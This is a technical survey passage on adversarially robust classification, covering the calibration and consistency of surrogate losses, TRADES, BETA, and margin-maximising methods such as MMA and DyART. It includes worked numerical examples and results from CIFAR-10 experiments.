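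Linear classifiers are simpler because the robust error at x depends only on the score f(x). Bao and colleagues consider weight vectors of length 1 and a Euclidean budget of ε, so the strongest attack lowers f(x)·y by exactly ε, and an example withstands it only if f(x)·y exceeds ε. When both classes are equally likely at x (η = 0.5), a score of zero gives a robust error of 1, since the attacker can defeat either class, while a score above ε gives 1/2. A convex loss has its lowest average at a score of zero, where the robust error is highest. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex loss is calibrated for these classifiers.

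They propose non-convex losses instead, including a shifted ramp. An ordinary ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is symmetric about zero, so φ(a) + φ(−a) equals 1 at every score. At η = 0.5 it therefore does not distinguish a score near the boundary from one far away. Moving the ramp to the right makes scores near zero more costly than large ones. The ρ-margin loss has this shape:

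φ_ρ(a) = min(1, max(0, 1 − a/ρ))

The ρ-margin loss equals 1 when the score is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the score rises to the threshold ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores.

Bao and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting two linear classifiers, one with a shifted ramp loss and the other with a shifted hinge loss. With an attack budget of 0.1, 1.2% of examples were close enough to the ramp classifier's boundary for an attack to push them across it, compared with 10.4% for the hinge classifier. The hinge classifier made fewer errors than the ramp classifier on clean inputs but more under attack.

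### Why calibration does not guarantee consistency

The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper also stated that calibrated losses are consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. The corrigendum also corrects their definition of calibration, but the main calibration results still hold with minor changes.

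Awasthi and colleagues extend the negative result on convex losses to generalised linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. The result covers the form used in adversarial training, which is the maximum of a convex loss over perturbations within the budget. They also prove that no continuous loss, even a calibrated one, is consistent for every data distribution with the restricted model classes they study.

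A restricted model cannot choose its score at each input independently. For example, a linear classifier with a single input x, a weight of size 1 and no bias term can only output x or −x. Suppose that 60% of examples are positive and lie at x = 0.11, the other 40% are negative and lie at x = 0.9, and the perturbation budget is 0.1.

| | Score x | Score −x |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
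| Average ρ-margin loss under attack (ρ = 1) | 0.994 | 0.68 |

The score x classifies the larger group correctly under attack, but with a margin of only 0.01, so its loss on that group is still 0.99. The score −x classifies the smaller group correctly under attack with a margin of 0.8. Minimising the loss therefore selects −x, the less robust classifier. The same problem arises without an attacker, since the errors on clean inputs are also 0.40 for x and 0.60 for −x.

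Awasthi and colleagues prove consistency for the ρ-margin loss under further conditions, chiefly that the model class contains a classifier that reaches the minimum of the surrogate loss. In the example, a classifier free to give each group its own score could bring the loss to zero, but neither linear classifier can. The condition on the model class may not be necessary, since calibrated losses appeared to be consistent in Bao and colleagues' simulations on two datasets where it does not hold.

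### A counterexample for every convex loss

Meunier and colleagues prove that no convex loss is calibrated under attack, even when the classifier can be any function. A loss that is not calibrated cannot be consistent. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts the counterexample to a full data distribution.

Let the inputs be distributed uniformly over a ball of radius R, with both classes equally likely at every input. The attacker has a budget of 2R and can therefore move any input to any other. The classifier assigns a score of 1/n to the centre of the ball and −1/n to every other input.

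1. The attacker moves every positive example to an input that scores −1/n and every negative example to the centre, which scores 1/n. All of them are misclassified, so the robust error is 1.
2. The loss is φ(−1/n) for both classes, so this is also the average loss under attack.
3. As n grows, φ(−1/n) approaches φ(0).
4. No classifier can have an average loss below φ(0), because φ is convex and both classes are equally likely everywhere.

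The loss therefore approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 1/2.

| Scores | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | ρ-margin loss (ρ = 1) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 1.313 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.744 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 1/2 |
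| 1 everywhere | 1 | 0.813 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Here the budget is as large as the data, but a small budget gives the same result if the sign of the score alternates in stripes narrower than ε. Every input is then within ε of points with scores of both signs, so the calculation doesn't change. The result depends on the two classes being equally likely.

In the table, a score of zero counts as a negative answer. Bao, Awasthi and their colleagues count it as an error for both classes. Meunier and colleagues object that this convention makes every convex loss inconsistent even without an attacker, because a score of zero everywhere would minimise the loss but have an error of 1. This dispute doesn't affect the counterexample, because none of its scores is exactly zero.

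### Why the ρ-margin loss passes

Frank and Niles-Weed give an exact condition for consistency when the classifier can be any function. A continuous loss that never increases with the score and falls to zero for large scores is consistent under attack, for every data distribution, if and only if

the lowest value of ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) is less than φ(0).

When the two classes are equally likely, the average loss must be lower at a score far from zero, in either direction, than at zero, the decision boundary. No convex loss meets this condition. The ρ-margin loss meets it because its average is 1 at a score of zero and 1/2 at any score of size ρ or more. A sigmoid loss shifted to the right, 1/(1 + exp(a − τ)) with τ > 0, also meets it.

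With such a loss, any score that minimises the conditional risk is at least a fixed distance from zero (ρ for the ρ-margin loss). Classifiers with nearly minimal loss therefore cannot depend on tiny scores whose sign changes under perturbations within the budget.

For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also show that the robust error exceeds its lowest possible value by at most as much as the average loss under attack exceeds its own. The proof combines two facts. The loss is never negative and is 1 whenever the answer is wrong, so the average loss under attack is at least the robust error. The lowest possible values of the two are also equal. For example, if training brings the average loss under attack within 0.02 of its lowest possible value, the robust error is also within 0.02 of its lowest possible value.

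The guarantee assumes that the optimiser finds a near-minimum of the loss, but the loss is flat for negative scores, so an example that is wrong under attack gives no gradient and training may never correct it. Also, ρ is a threshold on the score, and rescaling the score is enough to meet it, so the distance to the boundary comes entirely from the attack budget.

### When convex losses are still consistent

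The counterexample rules out a guarantee for every distribution, but a convex loss may still be consistent for the data at hand. The simplest such case is data on which some classifier has zero robust error, for instance because the classes are more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues prove that any loss calibrated in the ordinary sense is then consistent under attack. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that the robust error in this case is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0). With the logistic loss, φ(0) is 0.693, so an average loss of 0.07 under a perfect attack means a robust error of at most about 0.10.

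This case applies to image datasets if the gaps that Yang and colleagues found between their classes exceed 2ε for the whole distribution, and not only for the collected images. The guarantee would still concern the best of all possible functions, which a particular network trained on limited data may not approach.

For data whose classes overlap, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an exact condition for a convex loss to be consistent under attack. If the inputs have a probability density and the loss is calibrated in the ordinary sense, the loss is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. Two such classifiers count as the same if every way of labelling the inputs on which they disagree also gives the lowest robust error.

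Two one-dimensional examples show how the condition depends on the data. If the two classes have Gaussian distributions with equal variances and different means, the best robust classifier is unique only when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means at −1 and 1, ε must be below 1. For larger ε, "always positive" and "always negative" are both best, and mixing them produces a bad classifier, as in the counterexample. If the Gaussians have the same mean but different variances, the condition holds for every ε. Frank also cites a distribution for which the condition fails for every ε above zero, although the best classifier without an attacker is unique. It is an open problem which well-behaved distributions meet the condition.

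Frank's 2025 paper turns this condition into bounds on the robust error. They depend on how ambiguous the data become after the best possible attack, which moves the two classes towards each other. Suppose that η remains at least α away from 1/2 on the attacked data. The excess robust error is then at most the excess loss multiplied by

2.62 / [φ(0) − C\*(½ − α)],

where C\*(η) is the lowest conditional risk at η. In one of Frank's examples, η is 1/4 in one group of inputs and 3/4 in another, and the groups are too far apart for the attack to mix them, so α = 1/4. The multiplier comes to about 5 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows an excess robust error of 0.05 with the hinge loss and 0.20 with the logistic loss.

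As α approaches zero, the multiplier for a convex loss grows without limit. Frank also proves a weaker bound that covers convex losses whenever the best robust classifier is essentially unique, even if some attacked inputs are nearly ambiguous. No one knows whether these bounds are the best possible. An attack can make two well-separated groups of labels overlap, so clear labels on clean data do not guarantee that the bounds apply.

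### What this means for TRADES

The results on attacked losses do not invalidate the TRADES bound, which relies on calibration only for the natural error. When the bound is small, the robust error is close to the lowest natural error. But the classifier that minimises the bound need not minimise the robust error.

The theoretical version of TRADES and the version in common use behave differently on the counterexample. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the theoretical objective is above 2 for the alternating scores, however small they are, and exactly 1 for a constant score of 1. The alternating scores do not minimise it because its penalty is large whenever a score is close to zero. This does not prove that the objective is consistent for other data.

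The common version, with the KL penalty, is not consistent for every distribution, whatever the value of β. With scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the probability of the positive class changes only from 0.525 to 0.475 under attack, and the KL divergence is 0.005. At β = 6 the objective is 0.724. With scores of 0.01 and −0.01 it falls to 0.6935, and its minimum is log 2, or 0.6931. As the scores shrink, the objective approaches this minimum while the robust error stays at 1.

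Real images differ from this example because most have a clear label. Minimising the objective is not guaranteed to minimise robust error in general, but in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, giving its penalty more weight made the classifier more robust. The theory suggests that minimising the objective is most likely to fail to minimise robust error where the attacker can make examples of different classes look alike.

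### BETA: separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) identify a different problem, which arises with three or more classes. The attacker in standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy, which is high whenever the true class has a low probability, even if that class is still the most probable and the prediction is therefore correct.

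Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and every other class at most 0.10. Perturbation B gives the true class 0.49 and another class 0.51.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer wrong? | No | Yes |
| Cross-entropy loss | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Largest other logit minus the true class's logit | −0.10 | 0.04 |

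An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the successful attack, B. Maximising the negative of the logit margin (the last row), which Robey and colleagues call the negative margin, leads the attacker to B. If the maximum of the negative margin within the budget is positive, the attack has succeeded, and if it is negative, no attack within the budget can succeed.

The defender still needs a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the error, so the two sides need different objectives. Robey and colleagues write the result as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

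minimise over θ: E [ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ]

where δ\* maximises, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest value of z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) over the wrong classes j.

The BETA (best targeted attack) method runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class, nine on CIFAR-10, and keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin. Training then lowers the cross-entropy at the perturbed input. The searches can stop at a local maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that the example is safe.

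BETA corrects the attacker's objective but does not remove the convex-loss counterexample. With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the logit margin falls, so the BETA attacker and the standard attacker choose the same perturbation. BETA training therefore minimises the same inconsistent loss as standard adversarial training. Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of their method to future work.

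The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested with several attacks, including APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. "Best" is the checkpoint with the best results on held-out data, and "last" is the checkpoint from the end of training.

| Training method | Natural accuracy, best (%) | APGD accuracy, best (%) | APGD accuracy, last (%) |
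|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, all five have robust accuracy within two percentage points of each other, so the misaligned attacker seems to reduce it only slightly in standard training. BETA with ten steps has higher natural accuracy, though, at about the same robust accuracy.

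The clearer difference is in robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training. Against a 40-step PGD attack, the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell from 45.91% at its best checkpoint to 39.45% at the end, while that of ten-step BETA fell from 45.22% to 45.00%. Robey and colleagues conclude that an improper surrogate causes robust overfitting. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because BETA also runs nine attacks per example where standard training runs one. Pang and colleagues attribute the same decline to requiring constant predictions throughout the perturbation budget, and BETA's defender objective includes the same requirement.

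## Enlarging the input distance directly

In a linear classifier, standard adversarial training enlarges a margin without computing it, because the strongest attack has a simple formula. Deep networks have no such formula, so methods that enlarge their input margins directly, such as MMA and DyART, have to estimate during training where the boundary lies.

### Linear classifiers

Take a linear classifier with the classes y = +1 and y = −1 and the score w·x. An attacker who may change every input value by up to c lowers the true class's score most by moving each value against the sign of its weight. This subtracts c‖w‖₁ from the score, where ‖w‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The logistic loss under attack is therefore

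max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ c of log(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁)).

With the weights (3, 4) and c = 0.5, every example's margin falls by 3.5, so the margin of the example at (1, 0.5) falls from 5 to 1.5, as it did under PGD. Adversarial training is then ordinary training with every margin reduced by the same amount.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study what gradient descent converges to in this case. They assume that some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack. The loss can then always fall further as the weights grow, so only the direction of the weights settles. For any constant step size, they prove that this direction approaches the one that maximises

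min over examples of [ y w·x − c‖w‖₁ ], subject to ‖w‖₂ = 1.

The attacked versions of an example fill a cube around it. The limiting boundary is the one with the greatest Euclidean distance to the nearest cube, which isn't always the one with the greatest maximum-norm distance to the nearest example. The following table applies the formula to a single positive example at (1, 0.5).

| Budget c | Limiting direction | Euclidean distance | Maximum-norm distance |
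|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | (0.95, 0.32) | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training without an attack gives the greatest Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. As the attack budget grows, the boundary rotates until the maximum-norm distance is greatest.

The direction converges slowly. After t steps, its error is at most of order ln(ln t)/ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a dataset of two examples on which the error shrinks no faster. At a million steps this ratio is still 0.19, or an angle of about 11 degrees. Earlier proofs of convergence to the same limit required step sizes exponentially small in the number of inputs.

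The loss can take arbitrarily long to fall. For a budget c below 2 and any sufficiently long training run, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss at the end of the run is still above a constant that depends only on c, whatever the step size. The dataset has one example, with one large input value and many values smaller than c. The weights on the small values keep jumping back and forth across zero, and their combined 1-norm outweighs the progress on the large value. This construction rules out a universal guarantee, but it needs about 1.6 billion input values for a run of 100 steps, so it doesn't show what happens on ordinary images.

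### Estimating the distance from one gradient

Standard training of deep networks tends to bring the decision boundary closer to the data. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average distance from training and test images to the boundary on three image datasets. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary of that approximation. The average distance jumped after the first pass over the data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. Adversarial training considerably reduced the decline.

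With both kinds of training, misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving towards them. Some of this movement is necessary, since the boundary has to pass a misclassified image before the network can classify it correctly.

Early attempts to enlarge the distance used a first-order estimate, which treats the network as linear around the example. A 2018 method by Elsayed and colleagues estimates the distance to the boundary with class j as

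R ≈ [ z_y(x) − z_j(x) ] / ‖∇z_y(x) − ∇z_j(x)‖,

where the gradients are with respect to the input and the norm in the denominator is the dual norm. The method adds a penalty of max(0, γ − R), which is zero once the estimated distance reaches a chosen minimum γ.

The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but the gradient at x may not describe a deep network all the way to the boundary. The weight updates add another error because the method treats the denominator as a constant. Differentiating it would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), input (1, 0.5) and a Euclidean distance of 1, this approximation gives (0.2, 0.1) for the gradient of R with respect to the weights, while the correct gradient is (0.08, −0.06). The difference, (0.12, 0.16), points along the weight vector, so it lengthens the vector without moving the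 boundary. The approximate update therefore still pushes up the scale of the logits, even though the formula divides by that scale.

Ding and colleagues observed that first-order methods had not achieved strong robustness, and attributed this to the methods' reliance on local information. First-order estimates are still useful as starting points. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) presents an attack that uses one to set its initial search radius, then shrinks the radius after each success and expands it after each failure.

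### MMA: training at the nearest boundary point

MMA stands for max-margin adversarial training. With R(x) as the input margin, its basic objective is to minimise

Σ over correct examples of max(0, d_max − R(x)) + β · Σ over misclassified examples of L(x, y).

The first sum is a hinge loss on distance, which penalises a correctly classified example in proportion to how far its margin falls below the threshold d_max. Examples beyond the threshold add no penalty. Misclassified examples have a margin of zero, and a small change to the weights usually leaves it at zero, so they receive an ordinary classification loss L until the network classifies them correctly.

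Weight updates that increase R(x) are hard to find because R(x) is itself the result of a search. Ding and colleagues show that it is enough to find the shortest successful perturbation δ\* and lower the classification loss at x + δ\*. At that point the true class ties with another class, and the classifier is correct at every point closer to x. Raising the true class's logit margin at x + δ\* makes the classifier correct there too, so the boundary has to move further from x. The result assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique and that the step is small enough. A large step could bring the boundary closer to x somewhere else.

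In the linear example, the boundary point nearest to (1, 0.5) under the Euclidean norm is (0.4, −0.3). The gradient of the score with respect to the weights at that point is the point itself. Adding twice this gradient to the weights (3, 4) gives (3.8, 3.4). The score at the old boundary point rises from 0 to 0.5, and the distance from (1, 0.5) to the boundary grows from 1 to about 1.08.

This update is orthogonal to the weight vector, so it has no component that only rescales the weights. Scaling a deep network's logits by a constant likewise does not increase the distance, because the logit margin at a boundary point is zero and stays zero.

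#### The soft logit margin

The plain logit margin involves only the strongest rival class. When a different class becomes the strongest rival, the gradient jumps, which Ding and colleagues found made training unstable. They replace the largest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rivals:

soft logit margin = z_y − log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(z_j).

The soft logit margin is never larger than the plain one, and with K classes it is smaller by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. It reaches zero where the true class has a probability of exactly 1/2, whereas with ten classes a true tie can occur at a lower probability. The distance to this soft boundary is therefore a lower bound on the input margin, which makes it safe to increase.

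Softening brings back some dependence on the scale of the logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, one rival has 1 and the other eight have 0. The plain logit margin is 1, but the soft margin is −0.37, so the example is on the wrong side of the soft boundary even though the model classifies it correctly. Doubling every logit raises the soft margin to 1.27, which puts the example on the right side of the soft boundary without moving the real one.

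The soft margin also explains why MMA can train with ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the soft logit margin multiplied by 1 − p_y. This factor is 1/2 for every example on the soft boundary, so minimising cross-entropy there raises their soft margins at the same relative rate.

#### Searching along an attack direction

MMA can only approximate the shortest perturbation. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

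1. Separate the examples that the network classifies correctly from those that it gets wrong.
2. Run PGD on each correct example, using the distance found for that example on the previous pass as the budget.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and adjust only its length. If the attack failed, search outwards up to a maximum length, and if it succeeded, search back towards the example. Repeatedly halving the interval locates the point where the soft logit margin is zero.
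4. Store the new distance, and keep the boundary point for training only if the distance is below d_max.
5. Update the weights using the cross-entropy of the misclassified examples, one third of the cross-entropy of the correct clean examples, and two thirds of the cross-entropy at the stored boundary points.

In the linear example, PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 ends at (0.5, 0), where the answer is still correct. Extending the same direction reaches the boundary at (0.29, −0.21), a distance of 0.71, the true minimum. If PGD had changed only the first input, the search would have returned 1.67. Because the search can overestimate distances, an example with a small margin may drop out of the boundary term when its estimate exceeds d_max.

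Ding and colleagues added the clean loss in step 5 because without it, the loss hardly changed between a clean image and its attacked version, and PGD had trouble finding δ\*. Lowering the loss on clean images made the slope steeper and the search more effective. To check for attacks that PGD might miss, they ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images for their maximum-norm models. It never succeeded where PGD had failed.

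### Fixed-budget training as a bound on the margin

The theory behind MMA also describes how adversarial training with a fixed budget ε affects the margin. If the loss is the negative of the logit margin, an update that lowers the worst loss within the budget increases the smallest distance at which an attacker can reach the old worst loss. Whether the update also increases the margin depends on which side of the boundary that distance refers to.

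- If ε equals the example's margin, the old worst loss occurs on the boundary, and the update increases the margin itself.
- If ε is smaller, the attacker reaches that loss before the boundary. The update increases a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger, the attacker reaches that loss only beyond the boundary. The update increases an upper bound, and the margin may shrink.

For example, an image might lie 2/255 from the decision boundary when the attack budget is 8/255. An update could raise the logit margin at the attacked image from −3 to −2 while reducing the original image's distance to the boundary to 1/255. The training loss would fall, but a weaker attack would then succeed. For cross-entropy, the lower-bound case holds approximately when the budget is no larger than the distance to the soft boundary.

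This reading suggests that a large budget is harmful early in training, when most margins are small. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing a constant budget with one that grew from zero over 50 passes. The table gives accuracies in per cent. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classified it correctly under all the attacks, which were repeated PGD attacks on the model itself and attacks transferred from other models.

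| Training | Natural | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant budget 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| Constant budget 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| Constant budget 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| Growing budget up to 24/255 | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 | 3.25 |
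| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 |

Training with a constant budget of 24/255 produced a classifier barely better than guessing among ten classes, and increasing the budget during training largely fixed this. MMA, which in effect gives each example its own budget, was much less sensitive to its threshold. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered natural accuracy by 4 points, whereas doubling the constant budget from 8/255 lowered it by 16. At the usual budget of 8/255, however, MMA's best result was less than one point above standard adversarial training. A published TRADES model with similar natural accuracy reached 52.92% at that budget, and MMA with the largest threshold did better than TRADES only at 16/255 and above.

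Ding and colleagues also measured the margins of 500 training images under the Euclidean norm. After training with a constant budget of 2.5, the margins of 37.8% of the images were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA with d_max = 3. Constant-budget training had also increased some margins beyond 2.5. They conclude that it fails to enlarge the margins of hard examples. The comparison favours MMA, though, because the usual Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and the theory predicts that a budget as large as 2.5 will fail on images with small margins.

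### DyART: the speed of the boundary

An update that moves the boundary away from one example may move it towards another. In the linear case, changing the weights from (3, 4) to (3.8, 3.4) increases the distance for the example at (1, 0.5) but reduces it from 1.10 to 1.04 for a second positive example at (0.5, 1). Xu and colleagues, who developed DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), call such effects conflicting dynamics and measure them by the speed of the boundary relative to each example.

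The speed is the rate at which an example's input margin R changes as the weights change. Let x̂ be the nearest boundary point, m the logit margin and θ the weights. If an update raises m(x̂), the boundary retreats until the logit margin is zero again. How far it retreats depends on how fast the logit margin falls as the input moves outwards. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the margin gradient:

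∇_θ R = ∇_θ m(x̂) / ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖,

again with the dual norm in the denominator. Multiplying this gradient by the change in the weights gives the speed, which is positive when the boundary moves away from the example and negative when it approaches.

The denominator converts a change in logit margin into a distance. Suppose an update raises the logit margin by 0.07 at two boundary points. If the margin falls by 7 per unit of distance near the first point and by 14 near the second, the boundary retreats by 0.01 at the first and 0.005 at the second. Unlike DyART, which keeps the denominator, MMA uses only the numerator. Its update therefore points in the right direction for each example but weights the examples differently than its distance objective implies.

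A negative speed does the most harm to correctly classified examples that an attack can already reach, because their margins are too small to begin with. Xu and colleagues designed DyART to prioritise increasing the smallest margins, and they report that it reduced the conflicts in experiments on two image datasets.

#### The cost of a small margin

DyART adds to the clean cross-entropy a cost that depends directly on the margin R of each correctly classified example:

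cost(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The slope of this cost is −exp(−αR), so an example at the boundary has a stronger pull on the weights than one further away.

However, the published settings make this priority weak. Brooks and colleagues list them as α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 and a weight of 1,000 on the average penalty. The formula compares R with r₀, so R must also be on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The slope's magnitude is then 1 at the boundary, 0.91 at a distance of 8/255 and 0.83 at 16/255. An example on the boundary therefore counts only about 1.2 times as much as one at 16/255, which is twice the usual attack budget. α would have to be about 11 for the slope to halve over this range.

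The cut-off at r₀ has more effect on which examples are prioritised, because examples beyond it don't contribute to the penalty. MMA's hinge likewise excludes examples beyond d_max, and its slope is constant below that threshold, so the two penalties have nearly the same shape. The main mathematical difference between the methods is the factor 1/‖∇_x m(x̂)‖ in DyART's update.

#### The soft boundary and the price of the search

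DyART locates x̂ with FAB, the boundary-seeking attack in AutoAttack. FAB repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation. With K classes, each step needs the gradients of K − 1 logit gaps, or 99 for CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues reduce this to one gap by combining the rival classes into a soft logit margin with an adjustable sharpness β:

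m_β(x) = z_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β z_j(x)).

MMA's soft logit margin is the case β = 1. DyART uses β = 5, which brings the soft boundary closer to the real one. For ten classes, this reduces the largest possible gap between the soft and plain logit margins from 2.2 to 0.44. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and eight zeros, the soft margin rises from −0.37 to 0.99, almost the same as the plain margin of 1.

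Training begins with a warm-up on clean images, because the margin loss applies only to correctly classified examples and an untrained network has few of them. The boundary search still takes so much computation that Brooks and colleagues could run only three passes of DyART training for each initial trial when tuning learning rates and batch sizes. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, models trained with DyART were more robust than those trained with MMA or TRADES under several perturbation budgets. Neither MMA nor DyART targets a particular logit margin, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margins of published models trained with these methods are poor predictors of input distance.

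### Which parts of the method matter

Brooks and colleagues tested which of DyART's additions produce its robustness. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a first-order margin penalty, then changed the method in steps towards DyART. For each version, the table gives the model with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, the attack in AutoAttack that increases the cross-entropy loss. In the table, λ is the weight of the margin penalty.

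| Training | Natural (%) | APGD-CE (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, hinge | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With warm-up | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With warm-up and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With warm-up and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| FAB distance | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| FAB distance to the soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

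The first-order penalty with an exponential cost and λ = 1,000 would be the best method if judged by APGD-CE alone. But AutoAttack broke almost every example that had withstood APGD-CE on that model, so the 49.26% reflects the weakness of one attack. The cause could be an inflated logit scale, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The first-order update does reward a larger scale, but Brooks and colleagues don't test this explanation.

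Their figures suggest that the improvement came from raising λ, although they conclude that the exponential cost is very beneficial. With λ unchanged at 25, replacing the hinge with the exponential slightly lowered accuracy under APGD-CE, and the large gain came only with λ = 1,000. Their finding that a more accurate distance isn't enough is better supported, because both versions with FAB failed completely under AutoAttack.

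Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's success to its accurate margin gradient. This fits the mathematics, since locating the boundary doesn't help if the update fails to move it. However, they did not test the gradient's effect separately, either by adding only the gradient to a first-order version or by removing it from DyART, so other differences between the methods may have contributed. DyART's robustness also came with a natural accuracy 16 points below that of the same network after standard training.

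### Avoiding the search with a linear last layer

A method from 2026 avoids both the boundary search and the approximate gradient by returning to the linear case. Mousavi and colleagues, whose speech classifier is linear in the features of a frozen model, can calculate the distance in feature space to every rival class exactly. Writing m_yj for the distance from an example to the boundary between its true class y and class j, they combine these distances as

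m_τ = −τ log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−m_yj/τ).

The result is a smooth lower bound on the smallest distance, at most τ log(K − 1) below it. For three rival classes at distances 1, 2 and 3 with τ = 0.5, the bound is 0.93. MMA and DyART soften the logits and then measure a distance, so their soft boundaries depend on the scale of the logits. Mousavi and colleagues normalise each distance by the weights before softening, so rescaling the classifier does not change the result.

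Training minimises the cross-entropy minus a multiple of m_τ and updates only the linear classifier. The objective has no threshold like d_max, so it still rewards increasing the distance of examples that are already far from the boundary. This stage uses no adversarial examples. Mousavi and colleagues choose τ and the weight on m_τ using clean data, with a limit on how much clean accuracy may fall.

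## Whether output margins track input distance

A network computes its logits in one pass, whereas estimating an input margin takes a search with many gradient calculations per image. Most regularisers therefore act on logit or probability margins. This is justified in two situations. If there is a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input, a logit margin guarantees a minimum input distance. If examples rank in the same order by logit margin as by input margin, the logit margin shows which examples are closest to the boundary. Most adversarially trained networks roughly preserve this order, but two published models trained to enlarge the input distance do not.

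### The Lipschitz bound

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a Euclidean distance d never moves the vector of logits by more than L × d. For a correctly classified example, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that

input margin ≥ logit margin / (√2 · L).

To change the answer, an attack has to close the gap between the true class's logit and a rival's. If it lowers the first by a and raises the second by b, then a + b must be at least the logit margin. The logit vector moves by at least √(a² + b²), which for a given a + b is smallest when a and b are equal. With a logit margin of 2, the smallest sufficient change moves each logit by 1 and the logit vector by √2, so the input must move by at least √2/L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026)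 applies the same inequality to any alteration of an image. Bounding the two logits separately would guarantee a distance of only 1/L, which is 29% shorter.

Rescaling the logits leaves this guarantee unchanged, but L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the resulting guarantee with the distances found by the DeepFool attack on a network trained without regularisation. The guaranteed distance was about one eightieth of the attack's distance, a gap made up of three factors. Their bound on L was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find. Replacing that slope with the steepest one near each image would have lengthened the guarantee by a further factor of only 1.13. The remaining gap was a factor of 1.82.

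Lipschitz-margin training builds the bound into the loss. It adds √2 · c · L to every logit except the true class's, where c is the desired radius. An example then counts as correct only if its guaranteed radius is at least c. Larger weights alone cannot achieve this, because the added amount grows with L. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is stable but cannot distinguish between classes.

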